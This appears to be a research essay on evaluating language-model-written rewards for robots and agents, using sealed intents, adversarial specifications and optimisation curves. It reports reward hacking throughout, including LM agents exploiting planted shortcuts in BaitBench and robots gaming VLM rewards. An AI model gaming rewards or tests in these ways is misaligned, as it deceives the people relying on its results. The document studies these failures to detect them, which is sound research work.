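The nearest existing experiment comes from research on imitating users. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) showed 360 people recruited through Prolific a user's history and two replies in random order, one by the user and one by a language model, and asked them to pick the real one. Chance was 1/2. Raters would score at chance if the imitation were perfect, whereas in an identification test they should score above chance if the reward is good.

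### How many intents are enough

Suppose a method fails on a fraction p of the intents in a population. The chance that it succeeds on all n independently sampled intents is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. With 20 intents and no failures, the limit is about 14%. To show that the failure rate is under 5%, researchers need 59 intents without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048 and 0.95⁵⁸ is still 0.051.

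The intents have to come from different people, because one person's requests may share habits of wording and unstated conditions. For this calculation, the researchers should also pick one policy per intent at random and use the others to measure how much results vary between training runs.

Requiring a method to succeed on all 59 intents is harsh, because one that fails on only 2% of intents has a 30% chance of passing. Researchers can allow some failures if they choose the number beforehand and test more intents.

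| Failures allowed | Intents needed to show a rate under 5% | Chance that a method with a 2% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

These limits apply only to the population that the researchers sampled.

### What makes the protocol difficult

The most obvious objection is the amount of training required. Five policies for each of 59 intents means 295 training runs, and a comparison agent doubles that. A method that searches needs far more. Eureka trains 80 candidates per search, so one search per intent would take 4,720 runs. Eureka also couldn't work as published, because it picks the best candidate using a benchmark's formula, and a stranger's request has no such formula. Someone or something would have to judge the candidates without seeing the sealed list.

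Researchers could start with agents that need less training. Kwon and colleagues trained each negotiator on only 250 scenarios, so a study with 59 users seems feasible. ROSETTA shows that a group can also train simulated robots for many user-written goals, although its 116 requests came from only five people. A smaller study is still worthwhile if its conclusions are no broader than its size supports.

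Vague requests are hard for outside raters to score. If someone asks a robot to "make the room nicer" and lists "it feels cosy" as her criterion, raters have little basis for judging the result. Excluding such requests would make the method look better than it is, since people do talk to machines this way. The researchers could let only the person who made the request score the vague items, and report those scores separately. They should also let a method ask clarifying questions, as long as they fix the number in advance.

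The hardest case is someone who learns what she wants by watching the agent, as some of Blair and colleagues' participants did. Researchers who score the agent against her sealed list would then be using a standard she has sensibly abandoned. They can reduce the problem by showing her a neutral agent before she writes anything. This gives her a better idea of what is possible, but it may also teach her to ask only for what the agent can already do.

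She could also revise her request and list after seeing the first trained agent, and the researchers could then train a new agent. They would date and keep both lists, and score the final agent against each. An agent that meets only the second list may be what she now wants. That result would be evidence that the process helped her form a goal, but not that the first reward captured her original goal.

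## Testing with adversarial specifications

A stranger's request can still be too easy a test of whether a reward captures intent. Suppose she tells a robot to empty the sink and wants the dishes put in the cupboard. The dishes are clean, and the cupboard is the only place the robot can put them. A reward that only counts the dishes in the sink will produce the same behaviour as one that captures everything she wants, so the robot's success can't show which of the two the language model wrote.

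Bayes' rule makes this precise. A success multiplies the odds that the reward captures her intent, rather than only her words, by

P(success | reward captures intent) / P(success | reward captures only the words)

If a reward that captures intent and one that captures only the words would each succeed 95% of the time, even a thousand successes leave the odds that a reward captures intent unchanged. If the one that captures only the words would instead succeed 5% of the time, a single success multiplies those odds by 19. Researchers create this second situation with an adversarial specification, choosing the instruction or the environment so that a reward can fit the words, or the usual case, and still miss the intent.

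### Four kinds of adversarial case

- An unstated side condition. The owner says "water the plants", and her laptop lies open beneath one of them. She wants the laptop to stay dry but didn't think to say so.
- An ambiguous phrase. "Put the cup on the tray by the sink" can mean that the cup belongs on a tray beside the sink, or that the cup now on the tray should go beside the sink. If the only tray is across the room with the cup on it, most people would choose the second reading. A reward for having the cup on the tray would let the robot do nothing. The instruction "lie down" in the Text2Reward experiments was also ambiguous, but nothing in the scene settled which side should face up.
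- A shortcut that satisfies the words. The owner says "I don't want to see any crumbs on the floor", and the robot sweeps them under the rug. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* repeats a well-known example, a cleaning robot that closes its cameras because its reward depends on seeing no mess.
- A cue that reverses. The owner asks for a clean towel. During training, clean towels were always on the shelf and dirty ones on the floor. On the day of the test, the shelf holds a dirty towel and the clean laundry is in a basket on the floor.

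### One request in full

Suppose the owner says "make sure there are no dishes left in the sink", and this time the dishes are dirty. She wants the robot to wash them and put them away, but she is happy to leave a burnt dish soaking overnight. A rater watches the last five seconds of each rollout. The camera shows the sink and the closed cupboard, but not the bin.

| What the robot does | Literal reading | Intended reading | Rater's verdict |
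|---|---|---|---|
| Washes the dishes and puts them in the cupboard | Success | Success | Success |
| Puts the dirty dishes in the cupboard | Success | Failure | Success |
| Throws the dishes in the bin | Success | Failure | Success |
| Washes all but a burnt dish, which it leaves to soak | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Washes half the dishes and stops | Failure | Failure | Failure |

The rater always agrees with the literal reading but agrees with the owner only two times out of five, because the clip doesn't show what the owner cares about.

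Training would also favour the worst behaviour. Suppose the reward is 1 when the sink becomes empty, and the discount factor is 0.99. If throwing the dishes in the bin takes 20 steps, the discounted return is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If putting them in the cupboard dirty takes 60 steps, the return is 0.55, and if washing them takes 300 steps, it is 0.05.

A video of the whole rollout would solve the problem here, but not in tasks where important facts can't be seen. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters' judgements of task completion had a correlation of only 0.36 with the benchmark's scores on Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks where success can depend on how hard a robot presses on a patient. Raters may therefore need force readings or a look inside the cupboard. Vision-language models also make mistakes about visible facts. Lee and colleagues show Gemini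 Robotics-ER 1.5 giving full marks to a rollout that ended with the toy monkey held above the towel, not clearly placed on it.

Two controls would show why the robot failed. In one, the dishes are clean and there is no bin, so a failure there suggests that the robot can't do the job at all. In the other, the dishes are dirty but the owner states every condition. If the robot succeeds with the full instruction and fails with the short one, the unstated conditions caused the failure.

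### Terrain the designer never considered

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) explain how a careful designer can miss a condition. Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for those types of terrain and checks it on maps that contain no others. The robot later encounters lava. Alice's reward doesn't properly account for lava, so a robot that maximises that reward may drive straight in.

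Alice's maps contained no lava, so a reward that penalised it would have led to the same routes as hers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat her reward as evidence of what she wants instead of as a definition. They assume that she chooses a reward with weights w̃ with probability

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here w* is the set of weights Alice really wants, and M̃ is the world she had in mind. The route ξ is one the robot would take under w̃, φ(ξ) describes the terrain along it, and β measures how good a designer Alice is. In a world without lava, the lava weight has no effect on the route, so the robot can't infer that weight from Alice's choice. The robot considers many plausible sets of weights and plans for the worst of them.

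In simulations where lava covered 5% of the test maps, a robot that reasoned this way entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. In another test, two sensors had agreed about all the terrain in training, but at test time lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

The drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The researchers also simulated Alice, so the experiment doesn't show what real designers forget. But the same reasoning applies to any test of a reward. Alice can't add lava to the test maps if she hasn't thought of it, so somebody else should help choose the adversarial cases.

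### Stronger agents and flawed rewards

How much an omission matters depends partly on the agent's ability to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and an Atari game. Some rewards included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly. Others measured a different quantity from the one that mattered, or covered only part of the relevant area. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the researchers trained larger models, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

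In one traffic simulation, the reward was the average speed of all the cars instead of their commute time. The agent controlled a car joining a highway. Smaller models merged and slowed the traffic a little, but larger models stopped the car on the ramp, which let the cars on the highway drive faster and left the stopped car's passengers stuck. Anyone who tested the reward only with a small model would have seen the car merge properly.

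Training time can matter as well as model size. In the Atari game, a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement caused no decline in the true reward as models grew. But when the researchers trained an agent for longer on what appears to be the same reward, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

These results are more than four years old, and the researchers defined the true rewards themselves. Later work used rewards learned from human judgements. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that true performance eventually declines as an agent optimises such a reward more strongly. But they measured "true" performance with another fixed model, which stood in for human labels.

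*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a language-model reward. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer while the upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers trained policies on rewards from Robometer, a model that scores video frames against an instruction, and from RoboReward 8B, Lee and colleagues' vision-language model. They also trained policies on the simulator's own measure of completion. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the upper drawer in 14.1%.

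| Source of the reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A researcher looking only at success would have approved all three rewards. The effect also appeared on a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure.

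Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy check, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, but the overall figure hid this because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

The explanation lies in how training shifts behaviour. If training limits how far a policy moves from its starting point, the best policy produces a rollout ξ with probability

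π(ξ) ∝ π₀(ξ) × exp(r(ξ) / β)

where π₀(ξ) is its original probability, r(ξ) is its reward and β sets the strength of the limit. A type of rollout becomes more common if it scores above the rollouts it can replace, even if it scores no higher than a success. Opening the wrong drawer scored well above feeble attempts, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures replaced them.

Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three cube arrangements would cause trouble in a stacking task. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they picked, but didn't raise it in the other two. But the simulator determined which object was right, so the experiment starts from a clear instruction and can't show whether a reward captures something the user left unsaid.

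### When colour stops predicting size

A reward trained on correct feedback can also track the wrong feature. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained rewards on pairs of simulated robot runs. The robot handled the larger of two cubes in one run and the smaller in the other, and the label always favoured the run with the larger. Within each task, the larger cube was always the same colour. They then swapped the colours and counted how often the reward still scored the preferred run higher. These are the results for rewards trained on images of one task at a time.

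| Task | Original colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the larger cube | 83% | 17% |
| Pushing it | 100% | 61% |
| Placing it | 98% | 46% |
| Pulling it | 100% | 5% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the learned reward for pulling followed colour almost perfectly. Ordinary pairs did not reveal this, because the reward scored 100% on them.

The researchers' method, ReCouPLe, adds a reason such as "the cube is larger" to each label and trains the reward model to predict the preference from the features that match this reason. When they trained the better version on all four tasks together, it scored between 96% and 100% with swapped colours. Some of the gain came from the variety of the tasks. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so training on all four without any reasons raised accuracy on pulling from 5% to 59%.

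### Optional shortcuts

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks and let language-model agents decide whether to use them. Each agent wrote a program to make predictions from a table of data and tried to get the best score on a public test set. The researchers then scored the program on a hidden set where the shortcut didn't work.

In one task, each row belonged to an entity, such as a user, and the number to predict was

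y = β · x + b_e + noise

Here x is the row's features, and b_e is an offset specific to entity e. The first two terms each accounted for about 40% of the variation, and noise accounted for the rest. A model that predicts from x alone, as intended, can learn only the first term. But the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could recover most of the offset by averaging an entity's earlier values. The hidden set contained only new entities.

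Two language-model judges reviewed runs by seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and on average classified 57.1% as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% in the entity task and 72.5% in a task where the public test contained near-copies of training rows. It was 16.3% in the third task, where the labels were random.

Whether using the entity shortcut goes against the user's intent is debatable. The basic instructions asked for the lowest error and banned the use of test labels, but they didn't ban looking up an entity's earlier values. A company that wants predictions about its existing customers would want the model to use those values. The other half of the runs provide fairer evidence, because their instructions explicitly ruled out gains from entity overlap and duplication. The rate in those runs was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% under the basic instructions.

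Prasad and colleagues checked the judges against 31 human labels, mostly for difficult runs. After they excluded unclear verdicts, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases. The judges agreed with each other in 23 of those cases, but in five of those 23 they both disagreed with the human label. A sample of mostly difficult runs can't show how accurate the judges are overall, but these shared errors are a reason not to treat their 93.6% agreement across all runs as a measure of accuracy.

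Neither BaitBench nor the ReCouPLe experiments directly test a language-model reward against the judgment of the person whose intent it is meant to capture. In ReCouPLe, a rule generated the preferences, and the language model only encoded the task descriptions and reasons. In BaitBench, the agents pursued an ordinary test score, and the researchers decided what counted as cheating.

### A test under growing optimisation

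Researchers could combine these ideas by testing a language-model reward as they optimize more strongly against it. They would save copies of a policy after one, two, four and eight million training steps, or select the highest-reward candidate from sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64. The intent-holder would use her sealed criteria to rate rollouts from every stage in random order, without seeing the reward or knowing which stage each rollout came from. The researchers would then plot her average rating beside the average reward for each stage. The reward would fail the test if her rating fell while the reward kept rising.

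An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why one stage isn't enough. A system produces three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rarest and worst output has the highest reward. If a search draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, the averages are as follows.

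| Outputs drawn | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.537 |
| 256 | 0.640 | 0.403 |

As in the earlier calculation with overrated behaviours, a larger search is more likely to find the bad output. But a small search improves quality, so researchers who stopped at four draws would conclude that the reward works.

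Real curves can take other shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists some, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery. A constant error in the reward does no harm, so researchers should compare the directions of the two curves, not their heights. They should also avoid claims about stronger optimisation than they tested. The curves can also diverge from the start. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained to assemble a nut collected high rewards from a vision-language model without ever completing the task.

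A comparison policy, trained for just as long on a trusted reward, would show whether long training itself harms behaviour. The researchers should also plot each serious kind of failure separately, because wrong-drawer failures can become more common even as the success rate rises. The ratings may also be unreliable, because a robot could learn behaviour that only looks right on video. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that learn to look good under evaluation without meeting the real objective.

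### Are such cases fair?

Failures on adversarial cases can matter even if such cases are unusual, because optimisation can seek them out. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied people who used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites code to raise a score. Reward hacks were common in their ordinary work, even after another agent had checked the set-up for known loopholes. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. This is a reason not to assume that such loopholes are rare, though it doesn't establish how often household robots would find them.

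The other objection is that a system shouldn't fail for missing a wish that no reasonable person would have guessed. An entry rule can deal with this. Before anyone trains an agent, ten people with no part in the study read the request, look at the scene and independently decide which behaviours would satisfy the person who made it. A case enters the test only if at least nine of them agree with one another and with the intent-holder. If all ten were guessing between two readings, at least nine would agree with one another only about 2% of the time.

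In the dishes example, nearly everyone would probably agree that the bin is wrong, but they might disagree about the burnt dish. The test would then include the first behaviour but not the second. Where people disagree, the system's best response may be to ask a question, so researchers can report how often it does. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents that manage software systems, counts requests for clarification separately from actions on the wrong target.

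*TestJack* (2026) applies a similar rule to coding benchmarks. A program can fail for missing an unstated requirement only if most language models meet that requirement without being told. For rewards, people should judge which unstated conditions count, because a vote among models would remove any condition that most models overlook, even if it is obvious to people.

The rule excludes private conditions that only the intent-holder would think of, which are covered by tests on held-out intents. Adversarial cases test whether a reward captures what other people could reasonably infer.

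Researchers should report failures on ordinary and adversarial cases separately. If a share q of real requests resembles the adversarial cases, the failure rate in use is

(1 − q) × f_ordinary + q × f_adversarial

Suppose a method fails on 2% of ordinary cases and 60% of adversarial ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of 31%, but that figure depends on the mix the researchers chose. In use, the rate would be 2.6% if one request in a hundred were adversarial and 7.8% if one in ten were. If both rates are reported, a hospital and a warehouse can each estimate their own failure rate from the share of adversarial requests they expect.

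Finishing a task and respecting its limits also need to be measured separately. *AM-Bench* (2026) gave language-model agents 48 computer tasks, each in a fully specified version and six versions with ambiguous or missing information. When the constraints were unclear, agents still completed most of the work they would otherwise have done, but broke the constraints more often. A completion rate alone would not have shown the additional violations.
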